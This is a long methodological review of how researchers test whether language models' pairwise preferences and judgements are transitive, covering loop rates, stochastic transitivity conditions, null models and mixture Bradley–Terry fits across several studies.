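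The estimate is right on average if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the answers. An adaptive design breaks this condition because it uses earlier answers to choose later pairs. In a simulation with 30 items and a true zeta of about 0.86, the average estimate stayed close to the true value whether the data covered 20% of the pairs or all of them, although individual estimates varied more with fewer pairs. Complete triads share pairs, so 260 of them provide less information than 260 independent observations.

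Pokharel and colleagues applied the method to three small models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama-based DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. The models chose which of two homeless households should get priority for housing, or which of two emergency patients was more urgent. The households came from three lists of 325 to 698 each, and the patients from one list of 500. Llama-3-8B had the highest zeta on all four lists.

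For all three models, the circular rate stayed about the same as the number of items grew. The researchers contrast this with a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced items, in which the rate falls towards zero as the list gets longer. But their test would give a flat rate for any chooser, even one that followed a Bradley–Terry model perfectly. They varied the length by drawing random subsets of a fixed list, and a random triad from a random subset is a random triad from the whole list. The rate falls in their Bradley–Terry model because a longer list there also covers a wider range of strengths, so most of its triads contain items that are far apart.

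Because the line is flat, a researcher can estimate the loop rate for 325 items by testing every pair among a random 30 of them, which takes 435 comparisons instead of 52,650.

### Loops in preferences over outcomes

The best-known evidence that language models have ordered preferences comes from the 500 outcomes of Mazeika and colleagues. They collected 20 answers per pair, ten in each order, and their adaptive design selected 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs for fitting. They fitted the version of Thurstone's model that gives each outcome both an average value μ and its own amount of noise σ:

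P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

With two numbers for each outcome, the fit estimates 1,000 numbers.

In the random triads that Mazeika and colleagues checked, the loop rate fell steeply as models became more capable, measured by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the largest models the rate was under 1%, which corresponds to a zeta above 0.96.

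A later version of the paper adds a comparison with a simulated chooser that answers "A" or "B" at random.

| | GPT-4o | Random chooser |
|---|---|---|
| **Average share of answers for the favoured outcome** | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| **Accuracy of the fitted scale on held-out pairs** | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| **Logarithm of the probability of a loop** | −1.61 | −0.484 |

A random chooser averages 58.7% instead of 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split ten to ten. The held-out accuracy shows that GPT-4o's choices, unlike a random chooser's, mostly follow one scale.

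The loop figures are harder to interpret. A random chooser should make 25% of triads circular, but the figure reported for random choices, −0.484, is the base-10 logarithm of 33% or the natural logarithm of 62%. If the base is 10, GPT-4o's figure corresponds to 2.5%, so it wouldn't be among the models below 1%. The comparison supports the claim that GPT-4o's choices contain far fewer loops than random ones, but neither figure is clear enough to quote as an exact rate.

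It is also unclear which triads the count included. Both versions of the paper refer to an appendix for the method, but that appendix covers robustness checks in one version and limitations in the other. Including pairs from the adaptive design would raise the rate, while including pairs filled in from the fitted scale would lower it.

A rate below 1% is good evidence of a broad order, but much weaker evidence about the order of similar outcomes. The list ranges from a gift of $10 to an asteroid that devastates the Earth, so in most random triads at least two of the three choices are easy. In Pokharel and colleagues' equally spaced Bradley–Terry model, for example, the number of triads rises with the cube of the list's length, but the expected number of circular triads rises only in proportion to the length, because nearly all of them involve close neighbours. Mazeika and colleagues' list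 could therefore contain many loops among similar outcomes and still have a very low overall rate, since 1% of its triads is about 207,000.

This also helps explain why the moral choices that Wasson and colleagues studied look much less orderly. A single loop keeps a whole set of choices from fitting one majority order, so a set can fail that test even when few of its triads are circular.

Rates of circular choices are comparable between studies only if the researchers collected similar numbers of answers per pair. If three items have strengths of 4, 2 and 1 and the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, the three choices form a loop 17.8% of the time with one answer per pair. Using the majority of nine answers reduces this to 3.5%, and with 90 answers loops almost never occur. Mazeika and colleagues had 20 answers per pair, so averaging explains part of the difference between their rates and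 those from single answers.

### Loops in judgements of answers

Models that judge other systems' answers provide a clearer test of how closeness affects loops, because researchers can pick systems that are close or far apart in quality. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* used answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks systems by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed system, the *baseline*. The researchers averaged the judge's token probabilities over both orders of each pair of answers. For each set of three systems, they then counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences formed a loop.

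| Gap between first and second system | Gap between second and third system | Loops with GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Loops with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large** | Large | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| **Large** | Small | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| **Small** | Large | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| **Small** | Small | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-4-Turbo produced loops about twice as often when the three systems were closely matched as when both gaps between them were large. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to the 25% expected from coin flips, whatever the gaps. Its verdicts hardly reflected the quality of the answers, and on more than 96% of the instructions, at least one of the three depended on which answer came first.

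Position bias accounts for only part of GPT-4-Turbo's loops. They were more common on instructions where a verdict changed with the order, but some occurred where all three verdicts were the same in both orders. Averaging over the two orders gave GPT-4-Turbo 17 to 44% fewer loops than assigning the order at random, but it gave GPT-3.5-Turbo slightly more.

Changing the prompt helped little. A checklist of criteria reduced loops slightly. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced position bias but increased loops, and allowing ties increased both position bias and loops. Researchers who turn on reasoning to get more stable preferences should therefore count the loops again.

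When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, the loops disappeared, and none of the 1,140 triads among the twenty systems was circular. A few became circular when the researchers used one randomly ordered comparison per instruction. Averaging over many questions can therefore produce a consistent order even if the answers to single questions are often circular. In a ranking of values, a pooled win matrix without loops doesn't rule out loops within single scenarios.

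The study also describes a "soft" form of non-transitivity, in which the order is consistent but the margins don't fit together. An earlier version of GPT-4-Turbo, which competed and also supplied the baseline answers, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it actually won 72%. This is a small misfit to the model rather than a circular preference.

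Even so, the misfit matters when every system is compared with the same single baseline. The researchers made 20 rankings, using each system in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the systems had the same rank in all 20, and on average 61% kept their rank between any two rankings. Some of these changes may be sampling error, because a tiny difference in win rates can swap two nearly equal systems, but the usual leaderboard format doesn't show that ranks can change with the baseline. A preference study would run the same risk if it compared every outcome with, say, a gift of $1,000 and ranked the outcomes by their win rates.

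The researchers' solution was to pair every system with every other in a round robin and then fit a Bradley–Terry model. They compared the results with human votes on Chatbot Arena.

| | Kendall's tau with one baseline | Kendall's tau with a round robin |
|---|---|---|
| **No correction for answer length** | 0.632 | 0.684 |
| **With a correction for answer length** | 0.821 | 0.863 |

The round robin improves the ranking modestly. With the length correction applied, it reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from 17 to 13, out of the 190 pairs that 20 systems make. Correcting for length improved the ranking far more. A full round robin also requires 190 match-ups between systems instead of 19. The researchers propose a design with fewer match-ups, which places a new system by matching it against opponents of similar strength, much like a binary search. It needs about five match-ups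 to add a system to a list of 20, and its rankings agreed with the human votes almost as well as the full round robin's.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report non-transitivity of 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, a newer judge that also compared answers to AlpacaEval instructions. This figure is the share of answers caught in loops, not the share of triads that are circular, so it can't be compared with the rate of circular triads expected by chance. If 14 answers are perfectly ordered except that the last beats the first, all 14 are part of a loop and the measure is 100%, although only 12 of the 364 triads (3.3%) are circular.

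Yu and colleagues also treat a pair as a tie if the verdict depends on the order of the answers. If A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, all three count as non-transitive. This breaks transitivity for "at least as good as", but it's unsurprising when A, B and C are close in quality and position bias decides one of the verdicts. So the 67.96% can't be compared with the 25% from coin flips or with GPT-4-Turbo's 4 to 8%.

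The same study shows that removing loops doesn't necessarily make a judge much more accurate. Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts to train a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B. Within each group of answers linked by loops, they ordered the answers by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that contradicted this order, about 20% of the data. Training on the remaining verdicts instead of all of them reduced the share of answers caught in loops from 64.28% to 50.50%, but raised the judge's agreement with human annotators by only 0.6%.

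## Testing transitivity when answers vary

A majority loop can arise by chance. Suppose a language model picks A over B 52% of the time and B over C 52% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that it will pick A over C 54% of the time. Even if that prediction is correct, with 90 independent comparisons per pair the three majorities would form a loop about one time in seven.

The absence of loops can also mislead, because the majorities can fit a single order even when the answers come from two. Suppose the model follows the order A, B, C in 60% of its answers and the reverse order in the other 40%. The 90 answers for each pair then split about 54 to 36, and the majorities fit the order A, B, C without a loop.

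Counting loops reduces each pair to a winner. Versions of transitivity for choice probabilities also use the margins.

### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Transitivity conditions apply to three items, labelled so that P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 0.5. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of worms choosing between odours, lists the three standard conditions. In the four-item example, P(A over B) is 60/90 = 0.667, P(B over C) is 0.667 and P(A over C) is 72/90 = 0.80, so this triple meets all three conditions.

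| Condition | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | P(A over C) ≥ 0.5 | 0.80 ≥ 0.5 |
| **Moderate** | P(A over C) ≥ the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over C) | 0.80 ≥ 0.667 |
| **Strong** | P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C) | 0.80 ≥ 0.667 |

The worm study also shows how to classify a triple from estimated probabilities. The researchers drew 10,000 sets of values from normal distributions around the measured preferences and classified each set. If the 90 comparisons per pair are independent, the same procedure puts about 96% of draws for A, B and C in the strong class.

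The weak form requires the majority choices to be transitive but does not constrain how the margins relate to one another. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) states that, for any number of items, a scale that fits those choices exists if and only if the weak form holds.

Single-order noise models, in which every choice comes from one fixed set of strengths plus independent noise, imply more. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over C are the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C. If A is chosen over B and B over C at least half the time, both terms are zero or positive, so their sum is at least as large as either one, and the strong form follows. The same argument works for Thurstone's model with equal variances.

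The strong form can fail when some items are noisier than others, as in the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 for A but only 0.1 for B and C. The model then picks A over B 63% of the time, B over C practically always, and A over C 75% of the time. This breaks the strong form because the model picks A over C less often than B over C, even though the averages follow a single order. The moderate form still holds, as it always does in this version of the model. Failing the strong form is therefore evidence against equal noise, but not necessarily against a single order.

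Song and colleagues also use two conditions that replace every 0.5 in the weak form with 0.75 or 0.9. They describe these as progressively more demanding, but a triple can pass them and fail the weak form. Suppose a model chooses A over B with probability 0.6, B over C with probability 0.6, and A over C with probability 0.3. The majorities form a loop, but the triple passes the 0.75 version because that condition doesn't apply unless the first two probabilities reach 0.75. The triple in the four-item example passes for the same reason. These versions are useful for checking a model's confident choices, but they can't replace the weak form.

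### Mixtures of orders

In a mixture of orders, each choice follows one of several rankings, drawn at random. No single ranking contains a loop, but the majority choices can still form one. Suppose the rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each used a third of the time. Two of the three place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A. With 90 comparisons per pair, the expected record is 60 to 30 for A over B, B over C and C over A. P(A over C) is 0.333, which fails the weak, moderate and strong forms of stochastic transitivity.

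A mixture does have to obey the *triangle condition*:

0 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The triangle condition holds because every order in the mixture totals 0 or 1 if we give it 1 point when A is above B, 1 point when B is above C, and −1 point when A is above C. If A is above B and B is above C, A must be above C, so the total is 1. If neither holds, C is above A and the total is 0. If only one holds, the total is 0 when A is above C and 1 otherwise. The expression in the triangle condition is the average of these totals over the orders in the mixture, so it must also be between 0 and 1. For a chooser that always follows the loop A over B, B over C, C over A, the expression equals 2.

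The original example gives 0.667 + 0.667 − 0.80 = 0.533, so it passes. The three-order mixture gives exactly 1. In the altered example, where the language model picked D over A in 60 of 90 comparisons, the triple A, B, D gives 0.667 + 0.80 − 0.333 = 1.133, which is above the limit of 1 by only 1.6 standard errors. The loop is much harder to explain as noise, because each of its three majorities is at least 60 to 30, more than three standard errors from an even split. The model's answers would therefore be good evidence against a single order, but only weak evidence against a mixture of orders.

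For up to five items, the triangle condition is both necessary and sufficient, so if every triple passes, some mixture of orders reproduces all the choice probabilities. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used this result to test people who chose 15 times between each pair of five items. With six or more items, the choice probabilities must also meet further conditions. A failed triple still rules out a mixture, but the choice probabilities for 50 values could pass on every triple even if no mixture reproduces them.

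Song and colleagues note that the weak form and the mixture model don't imply each other. The three-order mixture satisfies the triangle condition but fails the weak form. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 satisfy the weak form but fail the triangle condition, with a triangle total of 1.2. But any triple that passes the moderate form also passes the triangle condition, so passing both is no evidence of more than one order.

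In papers, "random utility model" can mean either a single-order noise model or a mixture of orders, partly because the Bradley–Terry model is also a special case of a mixture. If we add suitable random noise to every log-strength, each draw orders all the items, and the mixture of these orders gives the Bradley–Terry probabilities. A test of a "random utility model" may therefore be a test of either the strong form or the much looser triangle condition.

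In 1969 Amos Tversky reported intransitive preferences in people choosing between gambles. *Risky decision making* notes that a mixture of transitive preferences could have produced his data. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that a claim of intransitivity needs evidence beyond reasonable doubt, and that such evidence was lacking.

Their own method relies on a strong assumption. According to *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011), it assumes that a chooser draws at random from the mixture for each choice. If the answers to one prompt depend on each other, the totals can hide loops. Suppose a language model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A on half the prompts, and makes the opposite choices on the other half. Every pair then splits 45 to 45, which satisfies all four conditions even though the answers to every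 prompt are circular.

Song and colleagues tested 20 open models on gambles from earlier experiments that had induced intransitive choices in people. They report substantial and systematic violations of transitivity in many of the models. Sampling noise can't explain these violations, because they read the first-token probabilities directly. They also varied the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0. For a fixed prompt, lowering the temperature pushes every probability away from 0.5 but keeps the probabilities in the same order, so it can't change whether a triple passes the weak, moderate or strong form of transitivity. It can change the triangle result. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities 0.667, 0.667 and 0.333 become 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the sum of the first two minus the third rises from 1 to 1.4. A researcher who reports the triangle condition should therefore also report the temperature.

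### Comparing a count with a simulated chooser

A loop rate is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many loops noise alone would produce. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in their commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, criticised a numerical index of intransitivity because it was not based on a quantitative model of choice. A *null model* is one such model, a simulated chooser whose violations show what to expect from noise alone. The procedure has three steps.

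1. Compute a statistic from the real choices, such as the share of triads that are circular or the share of triples that fail the strong form.
2. Simulate the null model's answers to the same pairs, with the same number of comparisons for each, and compute the statistic again. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times.
3. Find the share of simulated datasets with a result at least as extreme as the real one.

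The simulation has to use the same pairs and counts, because both affect the number of loops. If the answers to a prompt resemble each other, it has to reproduce that resemblance too.

The simplest null model treats every comparison as a fair coin flip. If the real choices contain far fewer loops than the coin flips, they depend on the items in some orderly way. This test is easy to pass, because even a crude preference, such as avoiding anything that involves deaths, could be enough.

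A more demanding null model simulates each answer using the probabilities given by the fitted Bradley–Terry strengths. If the real choices contain more loops than the simulated ones, a single scale with independent noise is a poor description of them. If they don't, this shows only that loops are no more common than such a scale would produce.

The two null models give very different results for the altered example, which has two circular triads, the most that four items allow. Coin flips produce two circular triads 37.5% of the time, so the result is ordinary under that model. The fitted strengths produce two in only about 1 in 1,000 simulations, because A and B are almost twice as strong as C and D and nearly always win a majority against them. We can therefore use the number of triads to reject the single scale but not coin flips, although a record such as 72 to 18 obviously didn't come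 from coin flips.

### Choosing between films

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, used both null models. They asked eight language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral which of two films they preferred, drawing on 200 films. These included 80 that critics admire but few people have seen, and 80 box-office hits missing from the critics' list. Each model made 20,000 comparisons in five separate runs, with pairs chosen adaptively. Critics' favourites won 66 to 88% of direct comparisons with the hits.

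| | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|
| **Circular triads in the real choices** | 3.8–12.7% |
| **Circular triads from coin flips** | 25.0% |
| **Circular triads from the fitted strengths** | 16.1–19.9% |
| **Accuracy on held-out pairs** | 68.9–83.0% |

Every language model had fewer loops than either null model, and Jee and Shaw report the same pattern for the moderate and strong forms of transitivity. They conclude that the choices are more coherent than the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

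This is good evidence that the choices don't contain many unexplained loops. But a result below the fitted null also means that the simulated chooser is noisier than the real one. This is probably partly because the researchers set the temperature to 0, where repeated questions got the same answer 95.9 to 100% of the time, while the simulated chooser decides each comparison at random. Their fit also added fictitious wins, which probably contributed by making the simulated choices closer to even. A model with a perfectly strict order would also fall below this null, so the result doesn't show that the fitted distances are right.

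Jee and Shaw split the pairs into five groups and predicted the choices in each group from the other four. Accuracy was 82 to 90% of the maximum implied by how consistently each model answered, which adds evidence that one scale captures much of the pattern. The remaining errors matter more than they would at a higher temperature, because a model that nearly always repeats its answers isn't simply guessing on the pairs the scale mispredicts. Position may explain some of these errors, since the order of the two films varied at random.

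The rankings also changed little when the question was worded slightly differently. Four of the larger models were asked which film they preferred, which they liked more and which was closer to their taste. Rank correlations between the three resulting rankings averaged 0.843 to 0.884. Correlations between repeat runs with the original wording averaged 0.831 to 0.925 across all eight models, so the changes in wording had little effect beyond the usual variation between runs.

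When the question was which film to recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the other three rankings fell to about 0.26–0.31. A model may well order its choices consistently for each question, but a transitivity test using one wording can't show that the order will hold under another.

### A model that judges survey answers

*JEV versus LLMs* tested transitivity on JEV, a model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. A user sends JEV a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and it returns a probability for each answer, rounded to two decimal places. Unlike a chatbot, it writes no text. TypeSafe hasn't published the architecture, so JEV may be a new kind of system or an ordinary language model with a restricted output. In the test, JEV compared survey answers, for example by judging which of two explanations of interest rates showed more knowledge, which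 is a different task from saying what it prefers.

JEV compared every pair among 80 answers. Of the 82,160 triads, 639 (0.78%) were circular, far below the 25% expected from coin flips. This count gives a zeta of 0.970. On another measure, based on a sparse set of pairs, *JEV versus LLMs* reports 98.18% transitivity for JEV and 95.95 to 99.06% for six language models in the original study, so JEV isn't unusually consistent.

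The loops probably involve answers of similar quality. When JEV gave its chosen answer a probability above 0.95, reversing the order of the two answers changed the winner in none of 12,103 pairs. When the probability was below 0.5, which was possible because ties were also allowed, the winner changed in 36.6% of pairs.

The researchers also checked 11,841 ordered triples. The weak form held in 98.4% of them and the strong form in 80.2%. The baseline for the weak form here is 50% rather than 75%, because a transitive triad gives one ordered triple that passes, while a circular triad gives three that fail, one for each starting point. If the three probabilities were unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1, the strong form would hold in one sixth of ordered triples. JEV's rates are far above both baselines.

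The researchers take the gap between 98.4% and 80.2% to show that JEV is more reliable about the direction of a difference than about its size. That seems right, but the 80.2% probably understates how consistent the sizes are. Suppose JEV gives 0.99 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C and 0.98 for A over C. The triple fails the strong form by 0.01, the smallest difference JEV can report. Repeating a question changed the probabilities by 0.012 on average. In one of the studies, nearly half of JEV's decisive choices had probabilities above 0.95, where failures this small are easy to produce. A fair test would simulate a chooser whose preferences follow a single scale and add the same rounding and variation, or count only failures larger than a margin set in advance. Larger failures could still come from unequal noise, if some survey answers are harder to judge than others.

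### Is more of a good thing better?

A set of choices can pass all these tests and still become inconsistent when the items change slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for such inconsistencies in 100 of the outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. For each outcome, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions by changing the feature that made it worth choosing. With the original, these form a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most attractive. GPT-5.5 checked the order and the varying feature of 146 ladders, of which 100 remained.

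The researchers then compared each version with 30 fixed statements, asking about each pair ten times in each order. If a model prefers an outcome to statement X, and prefers a stronger version of that outcome to the original, then by transitivity it should prefer the stronger version to X. So as the versions get better, their win rate against X should never fall. Each combination of ladder and statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model.

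| Model | Picks the better of two versions | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning** | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| **GLM-4.5-Hybrid, without reasoning** | 98.6% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| **GPT-5.4, with reasoning** | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| **GPT-5.4, without reasoning** | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| **GPT-5.4-Nano, without reasoning** | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
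| **Average of all 16 configurations** | 97.3% | 59.5% | 77.2% |

The models almost always recognised the better of two versions in direct comparisons, so unclear ladders can't explain most of the failures. Yet on average about 40% of the curves fell somewhere, though most of the falls were small. The best-fitting curve that never falls explained, on average, 93% of the variation in each set of win rates.

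Ajayi and colleagues built a null by shuffling the versions within each ladder. They fitted a model to 80% of the pairs and tested how well it separated wins from losses in the rest, on a scale where 50% is chance. The real ladders scored 91.8% and the shuffled ones 66.4%. The shuffled ladders scored above 50% because some of the 30 statements are easier to beat than others. Like the coin-flip null, this test shows that the choices respond to the quality of the versions, but it doesn't show how often noise alone would make a curve fall.

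The analysis lacks a null model in which the chooser has a perfectly consistent order but makes noisy choices. If the true win rates of two neighbouring versions are 50% and 60%, and each has 20 independent comparisons, the better version will win fewer comparisons about one time in five. Each curve has six steps where this could happen. Noise is probably a minor factor here, because the researchers used temperature 0 and report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. A steady position bias wouldn't make the curves fall. It seems more likely that the models reacted to the particular wording of each version.

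The share of curves that never fall is a poor way to compare models. A flat curve never falls, so a model that picks X over all seven versions, or over none of them, gets a perfect score without responding to the differences between the versions. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, and only 58.0% of its curves had a significant trend. For the GLM-4.5 base model, which was trained only to predict text, just 10.1% of curves never fell, but 87.4% had a significant trend. The researchers scored that model from its token probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted as a fall.

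For five of the six models tested with and without reasoning, the share of curves that never fall was higher with reasoning. The increase was 17 to 33 percentage points for the three GPT-5.4 models. For the sixth model, GLM-4.5-Hybrid, reasoning lowered the share from 79.5% to 70.7%. Larger models weren't reliably better, since GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the average share ranged from 38% for outcomes about personal freedom to 68% for those about life and species.

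These results are compatible with the low loop rates that Mazeika and colleagues found. A model makes a circular triad if it picks the original outcome over X, X over the stronger version, and the stronger version over the original. But a random triad from 500 very different outcomes will hardly ever contain two versions of the same one. A researcher can look for such loops by adding a strengthened version of a few items to the list. In a complete design with 50 items, each addition adds about 50 pairs.

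## Whether pooled answers hide several orders or none

Most rankings of a language model's preferences come from pooled answers. The researcher presents each pair in both orders and in several wordings, adds up the choices, and fits one scale to the totals. Pooling reduces noise and balances out position bias, but the totals can contain a loop even if every separate set of answers follows a strict order. They can also follow an order even if every separate set contains a loop.

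### A loop made of orders, and an order made of loops

Suppose the equal mixture of A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B from the previous section comes from three wordings, with the model consistently following one order under each. The pooled record has the same loop as before, with A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 60 to 30. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three items the same strength, and its chi-squared total is 30 on 1 degree of freedom. The researcher can reject a single scale on this evidence, but the model's preferences aren't circular, because no wording produced a loop.

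This is the voting paradox, in which voters who each have a consistent ranking produce a circular majority. Chawla and colleagues trace the idea to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections and say Condorcet later formalised it.

Whether the pooled answers form a loop depends on how often the researcher uses each wording. If 60% of the questions use the A-B-C wording and 20% use each of the others, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. The loop disappears even though the model responds to each wording as before.

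The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose the model's choices form a cycle in prompts about work and the reverse cycle in prompts about home.

| | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Majority choices | Triangle total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | A over B, B over C, C over A | 1.6 |
| **Home** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | A over C, C over B, B over A | −0.3 |
| **Average** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | A over B, B over C, A over C | 0.65 |

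The averages give the order A, B, C, which appears in neither context. They also pass the triangle condition, which requires a total between 0 and 1, so they are consistent with a mixture of orders even though neither context is. With 45 independent answers per pair from each context, a Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled record has a chi-squared total of about 2.7, below the 3.8 needed to reject it. Separate fits to the two contexts have chi-squared totals of about 73 and 40.

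According to Wasson and colleagues, if every separate set of choice probabilities fits a mixture of orders, their average must fit one too, because we can combine the mixtures. Averaging can therefore create a fit to a mixture but never destroy one, though it can both create and destroy a single majority order. In their example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for the three pairs fit one order and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 fit another, but the averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a loop.

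Psychologists face the same problem when they pool choices from groups of people. Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021), in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone’s Individual Preferences*, warn that pooled preferences may bear little resemblance to any individual's, however they are pooled. But researchers can disagree about whether pooling explains a particular result. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*, maintained that pooling did not produce the violations of rationality in their perceptual task.

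### Three readings of an inconsistent record

When pooled choices don't fit one scale, the model may have one order with noise, several orders, or no stable order at all.

| Reading | What to expect when the researcher analyses each context separately |
|---|---|
| **One order plus noise** | The same order everywhere, apart from close pairs |
| **Several orders** | Either a different order in each context, or choices in each context that fit a mixture |
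| **No stable order** | Loops that more data doesn't remove, or an order that changes with irrelevant details such as which option comes first |

Win counts alone can't always show whether a model has several preference orders or none. If a model follows A-B-C half the time and C-B-A the other half, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if the model chose at random. If each order belongs to a different wording, the researcher can find both by sorting the logged queries by wording. If the model switches between the orders at random within one wording, separate pairwise questions can't reveal it. The researcher would have to ask about all three pairs in one conversation, where earlier answers may influence later ones.

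### Several orders in seven open models

Chawla and colleagues argue that several orders are often the better explanation. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on the jokes, moral dilemmas and cities mentioned earlier, and on 50 isotopes, asking which of two had the longer half-life.

They began by testing for a single order. For their null model, they calculated each item's Borda count, which is its average win rate against all the others, and fitted a curve that turns the gap between two items' Borda counts into a choice probability. The curve must never fall and must give 50% when the gap is zero, but it can otherwise have any shape, so it doesn't have to follow the Bradley–Terry formula. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve and measured how far, on average, the choices in each triple fell short of strong stochastic transitivity.

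The real shortfall was larger than the simulated one for nearly every model and task. To check whether pooling was responsible, the test was repeated separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and presentation order. The real shortfall was still larger in every reported combination. GPT-OSS 20B's pooled answers, for example, contain a loop. The model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

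This is good evidence that pooling over wordings and orders doesn't explain all the inconsistency. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that no single ordering could produce the choices, because a single order with unequal noise can also fail strong transitivity. The size of the shortfall matters more than its statistical significance. The excess in choice probability ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is too small to matter in practice, to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

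The test also doesn't control for the option labels. According to the published algorithm, the researchers drew two random letters for each pair and reused them for every wording and order. If a model tends to choose certain letters, the bias would differ from pair to pair and look like intransitivity, even within a single wording and order. The paper suggests repeating the test with fixed labels but doesn't do so. The effect may be small, but drawing new letters for every query would have largely removed it.

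### Fitting a mixture of Bradley–Terry models

The researchers' alternative is a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own strengths and its own rate of guessing:

P(i over j) = sum over components k of π_k × [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × s_ik / (s_ik + s_jk) ]

Here π_k is the share of comparisons that follow component *k*, α_k is the probability that a choice in that component is made by coin flip, and s_ik is the strength of item *i* in that component. The prior favours a small number of components.

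The researchers summarise each fit by its *effective* number of components, which is *e* raised to the entropy of the weights. This number is 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five have equal weight. For example, human votes on the moral dilemmas split into components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which makes about 2.6 effective components. An asterisk in the table marks a fit that failed the researchers' convergence checks.

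| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1 14B** | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| **GPT-OSS 20B** | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| **OLMo 3 7B** | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| **Qwen 2.5 14B** | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| **Qwen 3.6 35B** | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

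The highest counts are the least trustworthy, because a value such as 4.89, close to the maximum of five, may mean only that the fit used every available component. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered small numbers of components well but did worse with five, especially when the orders were similar. It also failed when most answers were guesses.

Failing the test of a single order isn't enough to show that a model has several. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest shortfalls in the study (0.077), so its choices clearly didn't fit a single scale, yet the fitted mixture had only one component. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge of half-lives collapse onto one uninformative ranking.

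Predictions of held-out choices give better evidence for the mixture. The researchers divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the choices in each group from a fit to the other four. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as both a plain Bradley–Terry model and one with guessing. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for city populations and jokes, even though several models had two or more components on those tasks.

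The components are easiest to interpret in the moral dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B has a single order, which ranks saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. The largest component in the human votes is similar (a rank correlation of 0.68), while the second largest ranks doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. Gemma 3 12B's components fit neither description.

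On factual questions, a component may just represent a mistake about one item. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's main component, Denver ranks 41st of the 50 cities, but in two others, with a combined weight of 41%, it ranks 3rd, almost level with New York. This seems better described as confusion about Denver than as several orderings of cities.

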